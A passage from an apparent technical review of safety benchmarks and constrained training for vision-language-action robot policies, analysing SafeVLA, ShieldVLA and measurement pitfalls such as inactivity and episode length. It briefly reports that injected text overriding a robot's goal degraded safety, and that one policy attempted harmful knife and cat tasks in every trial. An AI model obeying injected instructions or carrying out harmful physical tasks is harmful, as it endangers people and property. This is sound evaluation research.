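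Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a physical robot, a low-cost SO-101 arm controlled by SmolVLA, and judged violations from video. The robot visibly moved a bystander object in 4 of 14 failures and 1 of 26 successes. Three of the five cases came from one task, picking up a blue can, which also had the lowest success rate. Task difficulty may therefore explain the gap between failures and successes here too.

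### A separate axis, or part of general skill?

Fan and colleagues treat safety as a separate dimension that success scores don't measure. Their best evidence comes from five policies tested from the same starting conditions on RoboCasa-365. Success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of episodes without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Almost half of each policy's successes were unsafe, so the more successful policies had more unsafe successes.

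Lyu and colleagues argue that safety is part of general skill, so a filter added afterwards cannot fully supply it. In their tests, the strongest policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had the largest advantage over the weakest, ACT, where safe behaviour depended on judging distances. ACT's rate of safe success was 57% of OpenVLA-OFT's in scenarios about the order of steps, but only 34% in scenarios near heat.

They also varied the scene, the wording and the camera image separately, using five policies and ten scenarios. Changes to the layout, such as tighter spaces and extra hazards, reduced safe success and raised safety cost the most. Degraded images also hurt performance considerably, and safety cost rose before safe success had fully collapsed. Ordinary paraphrases and rewrites did little harm. Safety deteriorated sharply only when commands were ambiguous, asked for something unsafe, or contained injected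 text meant to override the original goal.

The result for paraphrases is encouraging but narrow, because a policy that recognises a paraphrase doesn't need to move the arm anywhere new. The experiment didn't cover unfamiliar feasible goals, missing objects or empty instructions. The results also don't separate violations in successful runs from those in failed runs at each level of difficulty, so they can't show whether failures became more dangerous as the wording got stranger.

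*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to test both views. Its benchmark has 75 tasks, including reaching around clutter and around a human hand holding an object. The team used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, then fine-tuned eight VLAs on them. Unlike the other two benchmarks, this one ends an episode at the first violation and records a failure, so a success is always a safe success.

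Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on either 50 or 500 demonstrations per task and tested it around unfamiliar hands and objects. With more data, success rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%, as the skill view predicts. But every demonstration was collision-free, so the model also learned more about avoiding obstacles from the extra data, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of greater task skill. The changes are also small. Each would amount to about four episodes at the benchmark's usual 150 per setting.

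But when Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%, while its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. Collision-free failures fell slightly, from 39.3% to 37.4%. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed most of the change. The skill view can still explain this if avoiding a collision requires more accurate spatial perception than reaching the target does, but then "skill" is no longer a single ability that a success rate can measure.

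By calculation, about 94% of failures in the original layout were collision-free. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out, or securely gripped the wrong one of two similar objects. In the hand-avoidance test, the motion planner, which had privileged information about the scene, succeeded in 87.0% of episodes and never collided, even when it failed. This shows that a system that knows where everything is can fail its task without colliding, though a VLA has to work out where things are from images.

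Fan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can improve safety separately from success. They collected 607 pairs of episodes in which π0.5 completed the same task from the same starting state, once safely and once unsafely. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the safe episode in each pair. Across three training runs, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success went from 99.5% to 98.7%. Because both episodes in each pair succeeded, the model could not have learned to prefer the safe one from success labels. Fine-tuning on safe successes alone raised the share of violation-free episodes to only 86.0% to 88.0%.

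This result counts against the strong claim that safety cannot improve unless general skill does. It does not show that the improvement would hold for unfamiliar instructions, because the tests used familiar tasks. Nearly all the unsafe examples involved nudging a bystander object by more than 5 mm, which is much less serious than spilling hot oil. Lyu and colleagues' more modest claim still holds, because a robot that does not see the glass cannot steer around it.

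### How the measurement can go wrong

The choice of force limit can change whether violations are more common in failures or in successes. Averaged over the nine policies on RoboCasa-365, the published figures imply violations in about 57% of failures and 46% of successes when the limit is 200 newtons. At 100 newtons, the shares are 77% and 71%. At 500 newtons, they are 21% and 25%, which makes successes look more dangerous than failures.

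The likely reason is the tilt rule, which then accounts for about two thirds of unsafe episodes. The rule applies only while the robot is carrying an object, so a robot that never grips one cannot break it. Fan and colleagues found that moderate changes in thresholds mostly preserved the ranking of policies, but the size of the gap could still change.

Episode length alone can create a gap in violation rates between successes and failures. Many evaluations stop an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failure run until time is up. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of a violation, successes take 100 steps, and failures last 300. Then 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% of successes and 1 − 0.999^300 = 25.9% of failures will include at least one violation. That gap is as large as the one for OpenVLA-OFT in ForesightSafety-VLA, even though steps in failures are no more dangerous than steps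 in successes. Comparing violations per step, or only over the first 100 steps, would remove this effect.

Stopping each episode at the first violation causes a different problem. Under the rules of LIBERO-Safety, P(unsafe | success) is zero by definition, so the gap can never be negative and cannot show whether safety and success are independent. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets each simulated episode continue after a violation, so a robot can knock something over and still complete the task. Even then, a positive gap does not show that confusion about the task made the robot unsafe, because the violation can cause the failure. For example, a robot that tips over the bottle it was supposed to lift may have made the task impossible.

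Inactivity can make a poor policy look safe. Peng and colleagues found that policies without fine-tuning on their tasks appeared safe in 78% to 83% of episodes, but 30% to 54% of the episodes in which the robot touched a task object contained a violation. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched a task object in 41% of episodes and committed a violation in 54% of those. After fine-tuning, it touched one in 84% of episodes and committed a violation in 21% of those. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overall violation rate of about 22% before fine-tuning and 18% after, which hides most of the improvement.

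*SafeStage* (2026) warns that a robot may also fail before it reaches the dangerous part of a task. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing the number of violations by the number of times one could have occurred. For grasp stability, for example, it measures the share of grasps that are unstable, so a robot that never picks anything up is not scored as safe just because it never drops anything.

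Inactivity does not undermine every benchmark. In SafeVLA-Bench, counting only episodes in which the robot touched something changed no policy's safety rate by more than 3.8 points. Correcting for inactivity can also be a mistake, because when an instruction is empty or impossible, developers want the robot to stay inactive, and a measure that ignores inactive episodes would discard that behaviour. For such instructions, an evaluation needs to report both how often the robot acted and how often it caused a violation when it did.

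Incompetence can look like caution even when the robot acts. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a policy controlling a low-cost arm was given harmful tasks involving a knife, vitamins and a cat. It attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The other 11 attempts failed because the policy and the arm had limited abilities. If only outcomes were recorded and the robot broke nothing, those 11 trials would count as safe failures, but a more capable arm would probably have completed more of them. Evaluators can catch this by recording what the robot attempted as well as what it achieved.

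## Training a policy with safety costs that ignore the instruction

Developers can train a robot on two separate scores, one for completing the task and one for safety violations. If the penalty for a violation is the same under every instruction, the robot may learn to stay cautious even when it misreads the instruction. In simulation, this kind of training greatly reduces violations, but it does not guarantee safety on instructions outside the training data.

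### How constrained training works

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a formal decision problem in which an agent maximises reward while keeping expected costs below set limits. For Zhang and colleagues, whose costs ignore the instruction l, the problem is to find the policy that maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t, l)], subject to E[Σ_t γ^t c_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b_i for every cost i,

where b_i is the limit on cost i, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. In training, these expectations are averages over the training instructions and scenes.

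The Lagrangian method turns this into a single score. With one cost, the score is

J_R − λ(J_C − b),

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes, which gives an estimate of J_C.
2. The multiplier changes to max(0, λ + α(J_C − b)), where α is a step size. It rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it.
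3. The network's weights change to increase J_R − λJ_C at the new price.

Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and use a step size of 0.035. Suppose the cost limit is 2.32 and the average cost in three successive batches is 12, 7 and 2. Suppose also that the robot can take two shortcuts that each add 1 to the cost. Shortcut A adds 0.3 to the reward and shortcut B adds 0.5.

| Batch | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ | Net value of A | Net value of B |
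|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.035 × 9.68 = +0.339 | 0.340 | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.035 × 4.68 = +0.164 | 0.504 | −0.204 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.035 × (−0.32) = −0.011 | 0.492 | −0.192 | +0.008 |

At the initial penalty weight, both shortcuts are worth taking. After the first update A is no longer worth taking, and after the second neither is B. By the third batch the cost is below the limit, so the penalty weight drops slightly and B is barely worth taking again. In one of Zhang and colleagues' real training runs, the cost usually fell below the limit within about the first 1 million of 15 million steps and stayed there while success slowly improved.

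The limit applies to an average, so individual episodes can far exceed it. If 95 episodes have no violations and 5 have a cost of 40 each, the average is 2. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that errors in estimating the cost can push even the average over the limit. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving policies with the standard Lagrangian method and a limit of 25. In three simulated traffic settings, 18% to 39% of test episodes exceeded the limit, and 14% to 32% had a cost more than four times the limit.

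Inactivity can lower the safety cost here too. On a simulated race track, none of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated completed the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven a shorter distance.

### SafeVLA's recipe and results

Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a VLA trained by imitation in computer-generated homes. It takes images from two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving the base 20 cm or rotating the gripper. They trained it further on Safety-CHORES, a set of three tasks in a household simulator. The robot searches several rooms for an object in Safety-ObjNav, picks up an object in front of it in Safety-PickUp, and does both in Safety-Fetch. Episodes last up to 600 steps, and the test houses were not in the training set.

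The cost covers five kinds of hazard:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces delicate items near the one it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it dislodges a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
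- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something inherently hazardous, such as a lit stove.

The limit is set at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same base model with reinforcement learning but rewards only the task. FLaRe's cost on Safety-ObjNav settled at about 11.6, which gives the limit of 2.32 in the example above. Because the limit is set relative to an unsafe robot, it may differ from what is acceptable in a home.

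The table gives the success rate and average cost for each method. "Fixed penalty" is a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward at a constant rate.

| Task | SPOC, imitation only | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Safety-PickUp | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
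| Safety-Fetch | 14.0%, cost 14.0 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA's safety cost was 81% to 95% lower than FLaRe's, depending on the task, and its success rate was slightly higher on all three. The paper's headline reduction of 83.58% compares costs summed over the tasks, so it mostly reflects Safety-Fetch. The two methods succeed about equally often, so general skill is unlikely to explain such a large difference in cost. FLaRe, which trains on the task alone, quadrupled SPOC's success rate on Safety-Fetch but also tripled its cost.

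These totals mostly measure bumping into things. In a breakdown by hazard, corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA sharply reduced the costs from both, as well as from damage to fragile items and falls of precarious objects. But its cost for dangerous equipment, such as lit stoves, was 0.065 per episode, compared with 0.020 for FLaRe. Both numbers are small enough that the difference may be chance, but the overall reduction is weak evidence that SafeVLA is safer around such equipment.

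Zhang and colleagues also scored the robot on five hazard categories, including collisions with doors and falling objects, that the language model GPT-4 proposed after training. SafeVLA's total safety cost on these was 0.53, against 11.14 for FLaRe. This is limited evidence about new hazards, because the original five categories already covered 95% to 100% of the same violations.

### What the improvement depended on

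The training scenes mattered as much as the method. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost on Safety-ObjNav rose from 1.854 to 5.01 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. That cost is slightly higher than that of the fixed-penalty version of FLaRe. A robot that rarely meets a hazard in training rarely incurs a cost for hitting one, so the multiplier has few costs to weight. The experiment changed both scene size and hazards, so it can't show how much each contributed.

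Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties in place of the changing multiplier. The multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that kept the safety cost within the limit. A designer who fixes the penalty has to guess the right value in advance, and a value that works for one task may be wrong for another. In the table, the fixed penalty cut FLaRe's safety cost on Safety-ObjNav by more than half but did not reduce it on Safety-PickUp.

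Stricter limits produced lower safety costs, though a limit of 10% of FLaRe's cost may have slightly reduced success. The exact update rule also affected the cost, as two variants of the Lagrangian method ended with costs of 1.64 and 3.33 on Safety-ObjNav.

### Why caution might carry over to new instructions

A collision incurs the same safety cost under every instruction, so a rule that uses the camera image and ignores the words would reduce that cost throughout training. If the network learns such a rule, the rule should still apply when the words are strange.

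Behaviour substitution could also help. Constrained training has already made the familiar tasks safer, so a robot that does one of them by mistake may still do it safely. This is plausible for SafeVLA, whose safety cost stayed low in Zhang and colleagues' own tests with unfamiliar instructions. SafeVLA was also safer than FLaRe in new places, with an average cost of 1.0 compared with 10.5 across 81 kinds of scene that differed from the training homes.

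However, the cost limit applies only to the average over training episodes, so it doesn't ensure safety on rare or new instructions. An instruction that makes up 1% of the training episodes could have an average cost of 100 and still add only 1 to the overall average. An instruction that never appears in training adds nothing to the average, so the robot could satisfy the limit and still behave dangerously whenever someone gives that instruction. SafeVLA's training instructions are also narrow, since each involves a single target object in one of three tasks.

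### How far the cost could move

A guarantee is possible if the new instruction barely changes the robot's actions. Suppose a trained instruction l and a new instruction l′ have the same starting states. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the probability of any set of actions differs by at most ε between the two instructions. The largest cost of a single step is c_max, and costs are not discounted.

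The derivation uses coupling, a technique that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) applies to pairs of policies:

1. Imagine two copies of the robot, one for each instruction, that draw their actions from shared random numbers so that they agree as often as possible. While they are in the same situation, they choose different actions with probability at most ε per step.
2. The probability that they have disagreed at least once by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is no more than εt.
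3. If they have never disagreed, their costs at step t are identical. If they have, the costs differ by at most c_max. The expected costs at step t therefore differ by at most εt·c_max.
4. Adding up all T steps gives

|J_C(l′) − J_C(l)| ≤ Σ_{t=1}^{T} εt·c_max = (εT(T+1)/2)·c_max.

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) shows a closely related result that the gap between two state distributions grows by at most t times the per-step difference over t steps.

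With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and c_max = 1, the bound is 50.5. This is useless when the limit is near 2, since even a robot that commits a violation at every step would have a cost of only 100. Using the exact expression from step 2 instead of εt lowers the bound to 37.2, which is still far above the limit. To guarantee that the cost rises by at most 1, ε would have to be below about 0.0002. An instruction that sends the robot to a different object will change its action probabilities far more than that.

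The bound grows with the square of the episode length because it allows for one wrong action ruining every later step, as when a robot turns into a narrow corner and keeps hitting the wall. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems a small error rate does produce extra cost that grows this fast.

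They also show that the extra cost is much smaller if the robot can recover. If one wrong action, followed by normal behaviour, adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 2 and the same values for T and ε, this bound is 2 instead of 50.5. An extra cost of 2 could still double the cost of a robot near its limit, but the smaller bound suggests that training a robot to recover from mistakes may be more useful than trying to make its actions identical under every wording.

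### Recovery near unsafe states

*VLSA* (2025) criticises methods like SafeVLA's for treating safety as a soft objective without enforcing it while the robot is running. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, share part of this criticism but still rely on training. Their method is based on reachability, the control-theory term for whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state.

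They start with a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. Leaving out discounting, the safety value of a state is

V(s) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t),

the worst future margin under the best possible behaviour. A robot rolling quickly towards a glass has a positive margin until it makes contact, but if it can no longer brake or turn in time, V is already negative.

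A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate this value for each image and action. Its inputs do not include the instruction. When the estimate is above a threshold, training improves the policy on task reward alone. When it is below, training ignores the reward and adjusts the action to raise the safety value. The margins come from a vision-language model that grades images for dangers such as a nearby obstacle. Tayal and Nambi calibrate its grades with a label for whether anything unsafe happened in the episode.

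Tayal and Nambi compared this method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. The average cost fell from 1.82 to 1.44 on the Safety-CHORES navigation task, from 8.98 to 5.50 on Safety-Fetch, and from 13.4 to 3.5 for an arm reaching around a cylinder. They report an average reduction of 57%, but in their published results the summed costs fell by 55% and the five reductions average about 47%. The success rate rose by an average of 13 percentage points.

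Here, an episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without a violation. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation episodes. Zhang and colleagues, who count every completed task as a success, reported 86.5%. If the two teams tested equivalent policies, about a third of the tasks SafeVLA completed included a violation.

One ablation separates the effect of the new critic from the effect of how training uses it. On a wheeled robot, SafeVLA had a cost of 14.6 and a success rate of 34%. Using the new critic as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty lowered the cost to 7.8, with a success rate of 33%. Using it to switch between reward and recovery lowered the cost to 6.9 and raised the success rate to 54%. Most of the cost reduction therefore seems to come from the critic's better danger signal, while the switching mainly helps the robot finish its task.

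Tayal and Nambi tested changes in colour and lighting, but not unfamiliar instructions. ShieldVLA had a lower safety cost than SafeVLA in every condition. They suggest that the critic's estimates become more cautious under visual uncertainty and trigger recovery earlier. But the finished policy runs without the switch to recovery, which operates only during training, so this explanation does not fit the method as they describe it.

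### Training on predicted collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the Lagrangian multiplier but moves the trial and error into a learned video model. Given the current image and a proposed action chunk, the model generates the next eight frames. A classifier scores each frame for task success, and a small network predicts the probability that each action will cause contact with an obstacle. For every starting image and instruction, training compares 16 simulated attempts and favours those with more predicted success and less predicted contact. The multiplier rises when the average predicted cost exceeds 0.2.

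The robot can therefore practise without colliding with anything, though the video model and contact predictor still need examples of collisions. The team collected 750 unsafe episodes in simulation for each of four groups of tasks, and none on physical robots.

The limit applies to predicted cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. In one closely analysed task, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but the published results show collisions in 28% of test episodes. The same task gives only weak evidence that a changing multiplier helps, since holding it fixed lowered the rate of safe success from 48% to 46%. The multiplier's starting value mattered much more. Safe success was 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6.

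With obstacles near the target, as in training, *SafeDojo* reports that its method succeeded safely in 53.25% of episodes, against 45.00% for SafeVLA's method on the same base model. When the team moved the obstacles farther away and into the robot's path, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% for its method and 49.50% for SafeVLA's. On physical arms, its method succeeded safely in 70% of trials and SafeVLA's in 36%, with ten trials on each of five tasks.

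These experiments do not test unfamiliar instructions either. One of the 16 simulated tasks has a different instruction in the second obstacle setting, but its objects and obstacles change too, and the team does not analyse it separately. The team also optimised a separate policy for each task, so the constrained stage of training gave each policy little opportunity to learn caution that holds across different instructions.

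## Tests of a safety-trained policy on tasks it cannot complete

In simulation, a robot trained with SafeVLA commits few safety violations even when it cannot complete its task. This is some of the most direct evidence that developers can train a robot to fail safely. But the robot still tends to commit more violations when it fails than when it succeeds, and the number may be low partly because it moves less.

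### Forcing the robot to fail

Zhang and colleagues cut three policies' success to about zero by giving them new goals and unfamiliar instructions. FLaRe and SafeVLA are further-trained versions of SPOC, but only SafeVLA's training included a cost limit. The table compares each policy's average safety cost in this test with its average on ordinary instructions.

| Policy | Forced failures | Ordinary Safety-ObjNav | Ordinary Safety-Fetch |
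|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 2.20 | 1.85 | 8.08 |
| SPOC | 14.63 | 13.50 | 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 71.68 | 12.36 | 43.36 |

SafeVLA therefore averaged about two violations per failed episode and FLaRe about 72.

SPOC's cost barely changed either, although it had no safety training. It stayed near 14 whether the robot succeeded in 43% of episodes (Safety-ObjNav), 14% (Safety-Fetch) or almost none. That cost was stable but too high for a robot in a home. Safety training lowered it, while training on task reward alone, as in FLaRe, made failures much worse. FLaRe was rewarded only for finishing and not penalized for collisions, so it may have learned to keep pushing when it was stuck. Zhang and colleagues' project page shows this behavior in an unsafe baseline robot, which gets trapped in a narrow hallway and repeatedly hits the furniture and walls.

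The team does not report how many episodes this test included, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. A few very bad episodes can account for most of an average like FLaRe's. In ordinary testing, FLaRe's worst episode had a cost of 358. If the forced-failure test had 200 episodes, 40 at that cost and 160 with no violations would give an average of 71.6. Even so, a 33-fold difference between FLaRe and SafeVLA is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small.

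It is also unclear whether SafeVLA's cost in the forced failures should be compared with its usual cost on navigation tasks or on fetching tasks. If the forced failures were navigation tasks, its cost rose slightly, from 1.85 to 2.20. But the examples on the project page are all fetching tasks, such as "Go to a package and clutch that package". If the whole test was like this, the cost fell from 8.08 to 2.20. The robot would then have been safer when it was certain to fail, perhaps because it never found the package and so never reached for it among other objects.

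These examples also illustrate misunderstanding poorly, because the instructions are clear and the robot's difficulties come from a spear in its path, a wall edge and a narrow hallway.

### Changing the instruction

In a second experiment, which is more informative about language, Zhang and colleagues altered the instructions for Safety-ObjNav. They published SafeVLA's results for four kinds of change, but the other two policies' results only for synonyms. The success rates are consistent with about 200 episodes per condition.

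| Instruction | SafeVLA | SPOC | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5%, cost 1.85 | 43.0%, cost 13.50 | 82.2%, cost 12.36 |
| Synonyms | 74.9%, cost 2.51 | 34.0%, cost 11.40 | 57.0%, cost 41.48 |
| Different sentence structure | 82.9%, cost 3.96 | not published | not published |
| Garbled text | 29.6%, cost 2.55 | not published | not published |
| Different word order | 19.5%, cost 1.29 | not published | not published |

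Losing track of the task does not seem to have made SafeVLA dangerous. Its success rate fell the most with changed word order and garbled text, but its safety cost rose only with garbled text. Changing the word order cut success by 67 percentage points and lowered the cost by 31%. Garbled text cut success by 57 points and raised the cost by 37%, but the cost was still about a fifth of FLaRe's on normal instructions.

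Changing the sentence structure had the opposite effect. Success fell by less than 4 points, but the average number of safety violations per episode more than doubled. Over 200 episodes, that is about 420 extra violations and about seven extra failures. If those seven failures accounted for the whole increase, each would need about 60 violations, while SafeVLA's worst episode in ordinary testing had 10. The new wording must therefore have made other episodes more dangerous too. A developer who checked only the success rate would conclude that SafeVLA handles restructured sentences well.

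The network's design may explain how wording can affect collisions. SPOC's visual encoder combines the camera images with the encoded instruction before the network chooses an action, rather than using the words only to name a target for a separate navigation system. An unusual sentence could therefore change what the network extracts from the image, including information about a table in the robot's way. Nobody has tested this explanation.

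Three of the four changes also pushed the cost above 2.32, the limit used in training, which applied only to the training instructions. The cost exceeded the limit by about 8% with synonyms, about 10% with garbled text, and 71% with restructured sentences.

When synonyms were substituted in the instructions, SPOC's cost fell from 13.50 to 11.40, SafeVLA's rose from 1.85 to 2.51, and FLaRe's more than tripled. An evaluation that looked only for increases would favour SPOC over SafeVLA, even though SPOC's cost was still more than four times as high. Results are missing for the other changes, including word order, where SPOC's cost might also have fallen. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of SafeVLA's result to credit to safety training.

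### Are failures still more dangerous than successes?

The experiments so far test stability. Zhang and colleagues also tested independence by correlating cost with success across individual episodes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative one means episodes with more violations were less likely to succeed. They found a correlation of −0.1793 for SafeVLA, with a p-value of 0.01357, and −0.3946 for FLaRe. Because SafeVLA's result was not significant at the 1% level, they concluded that its safety was "largely decoupled from task success".

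That conclusion is too strong. The p-value means that if cost and success were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up in only about 1.4% of samples, which is reasonable evidence of a relationship. The same test would have led to the opposite conclusion at the more common 5% level, and narrowly missing a threshold doesn't show that there is no relationship.

A confidence interval is more useful here. Zhang and colleagues' published figures are enough to calculate one, because the p-value depends only on the correlation r and the number of episodes n, through

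t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

The value of n that gives p = 0.01357 is about 190. That is closest to Safety-ObjNav, which has 200 test houses, while the other two tasks have 171 and 172. The standard method then converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For SafeVLA, z is −0.181 and the standard error is 0.073. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.31 to −0.04. The interval excludes zero, but it includes values too small to matter much.

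If FLaRe's test had the same number of episodes as SafeVLA's, the interval for its correlation is about −0.51 to −0.27, and the difference between the two policies' correlations has a p-value of about 0.02. This does not meet the 1% standard, so the data would not establish that SafeVLA's correlation is weaker than FLaRe's. The most reasonable reading is that safety training probably weakened the link between failure and violations but did not remove it.

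Part of the weakening may also be a statistical effect called range restriction, in which a correlation shrinks because one of the quantities varies less. When one quantity is a yes-or-no outcome such as success, the size of the correlation is

|r| = (C_F − C_S) √(s(1 − s)) / σ,

where C_F and C_S are the average costs of failures and successes, s is the success rate, and σ is the standard deviation of cost over all episodes. With s at 86.5%, there are few failures to compare. If half the episodes had failed, with the same difference in cost and the same variation within each group, the correlation would have been about −0.26 instead of −0.18.

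The formula also shows that a small correlation can occur even when average cost differs greatly between successes and failures. For SafeVLA, it implies that C_F − C_S is about 0.52σ. If σ were 3, which is possible for costs between 0 and 10 with an average of 1.85, the average cost would be about 1.6 in successes and twice that, 3.2, in failures. Publishing the two averages would show the difference more directly than a correlation.

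Zhang and colleagues' claim that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10 cannot be true of Safety-Fetch. When Tayal and Nambi tested SafeVLA on that task, it succeeded without violations in 34% of episodes. If none of the other 66% had a cost above 10, the average could not have exceeded 6.6, but they measured 8.98. The claim that safety training removed the worst accidents therefore probably applies only to the simpler navigation task.

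The negative correlation implies that SafeVLA's failures on normal instructions had a higher average cost than its overall average of 1.85. With the word order changed, 80.5% of episodes failed and the average cost over all episodes was 1.285. The average cost of those failures was at most 1.285/0.805 = 1.60, the value if the successes had no violations. Failures with scrambled wording were therefore safer on average than failures on normal instructions.

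This makes sense if the reason for a failure affects how dangerous it is. A robot that understands its instruction usually fails because the house is difficult. For example, it gets stuck behind furniture, which leads to collisions. A robot with a scrambled instruction also fails in easy houses, where there is less to hit. If so, misunderstanding is not dangerous in itself. But the results would be the same if the robot did less after a scrambled instruction.

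### Does the policy just stop moving?

Zhang and colleagues' descriptions suggest that SafeVLA might limit its cost on tasks it cannot complete by slowing down or stopping. In the paper, they describe it "ceasing extensive movement" in extreme failures. On the project page, they add that the robot is more likely to slow down, try another path cautiously or "terminate the attempt". An earlier project page, *pku safevla*, describes the robot slowing down in narrow corners and when it observes its surroundings. One of SafeVLA's 20 actions ends the episode, after which the episode's cost cannot grow.

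SafeVLA may have committed fewer violations in the forced-failure test because it stopped earlier. If SPOC and FLaRe used all 600 steps and every policy committed violations at a constant rate, SPOC would reach SafeVLA's total of 2.20 after about 90 steps, and FLaRe after about 18. SafeVLA could therefore have a lower total than SPOC without being any more careful, if it stopped after about 90 steps. For early stopping to explain the difference from FLaRe, SafeVLA would have to stop after about 18 steps, during which the base can travel at most 3.6 metres.

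The rate is unlikely to be constant, however. A robot that gets stuck after 200 steps may have no violations before that and hundreds afterwards. If SafeVLA stops soon after its first collision, it can avoid most of the violations while still moving for much of the episode. That would be a useful skill, and quite different from never moving at all.

Stopping cannot be the main reason for SafeVLA's low safety cost on ordinary tasks. SafeVLA found its target in 86.5% of the Safety-ObjNav episodes, which require travelling between rooms, and its safety cost was still less than a sixth of FLaRe's. Tayal and Nambi argue that Lagrangian training makes a policy too conservative, because it penalises safety cost throughout training, even where there is no danger. Even if so, SafeVLA completed slightly more tasks than FLaRe in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It is still unclear what the robot does when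 it has no achievable target.

Two more measurements would help explain SafeVLA's low total costs. Cost per step would show whether short episodes account for them. Cost per metre would help identify a robot that stays active for all 600 steps but mostly turns on the spot. Suppose SafeVLA travelled 3 metres in an average forced failure and SPOC travelled 30. SafeVLA's cost would then be 0.73 per metre and SPOC's 0.49, so the safety-trained robot would be more dangerous per metre travelled.

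Neither measurement is enough on its own. A robot wedged in a corner covers almost no distance, so its cost per metre becomes very high even if it touches the wall only once or twice. An evaluation should also record how many episodes the robot itself ended, and whether it stopped before or after its first violation.

If SafeVLA does stop when it is lost, that is still an improvement over policies trained only by imitation, which hardly ever stand still when given a meaningless instruction. Standing still is a good response for a robot with empty hands in an empty hallway. But a robot that is safe only because it stops loses that protection once something makes it move again, such as a planning model that keeps sending it to other rooms, while a robot that has learned to avoid obstacles could keep searching safely.

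### Changes to what the robot sees

Zhang and colleagues also changed how the test houses looked without changing the instructions. They varied the colours of walls and floors, the lighting and the materials of objects, first separately and then all together.

| Safety-ObjNav condition | SafeVLA's success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original appearance | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| New colours | 80.4% | 3.10 |
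| New lighting | 83.3% | 2.49 |
| New materials | 83.9% | 2.98 |
| All three | 81.7% | 3.21 |

On average, these changes cut success by only 4 percentage points but raised the cost by 59%. The four changes to the instruction cut success by 35 points and raised the cost by 39%. The robot seems to use the words mainly to find its target and the images mainly to avoid hitting things. Training with costs that do not depend on the instruction should encourage this division, although the result for restructured sentences shows that it is not strict.

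In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues degraded the camera images directly. Flipping the images reduced success to 62.8% and raised the cost to 3.54. Adding random noise left success at 82.0% and raised the cost to 2.64.

The effect of colour was at least as large on Safety-Fetch, where new colours raised SafeVLA's cost to about 15.3. The paper reports the ordinary cost as 8.08 in the main results and 8.98 in the comparison with altered scenes, but the increase is at least 70% from either figure. On Safety-PickUp, however, the cost fell when the team applied all three changes together.

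Tayal and Nambi obtained similar results when they tested SafeVLA themselves. New colours raised its average cost from 1.82 to 3.42 on the navigation task and from 8.98 to 15.1 on Safety-Fetch. The cost of a policy trained with SafeVLA's method on a different wheeled robot rose from 14.6 to 22.6. In each case, the share of episodes that the robot completed without any violation fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. On the navigation task, a 5-point drop is a net loss of ten safe successes in 200 episodes, while the higher average cost means 320 more violations. Most of the added cost therefore probably came from extra violations in episodes that would have failed or included a violation anyway.

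This finding matters more in practice than the garbled-text result. A home robot will see unfamiliar walls and lamps on its first day, and its success rate will barely show that it is colliding more often.

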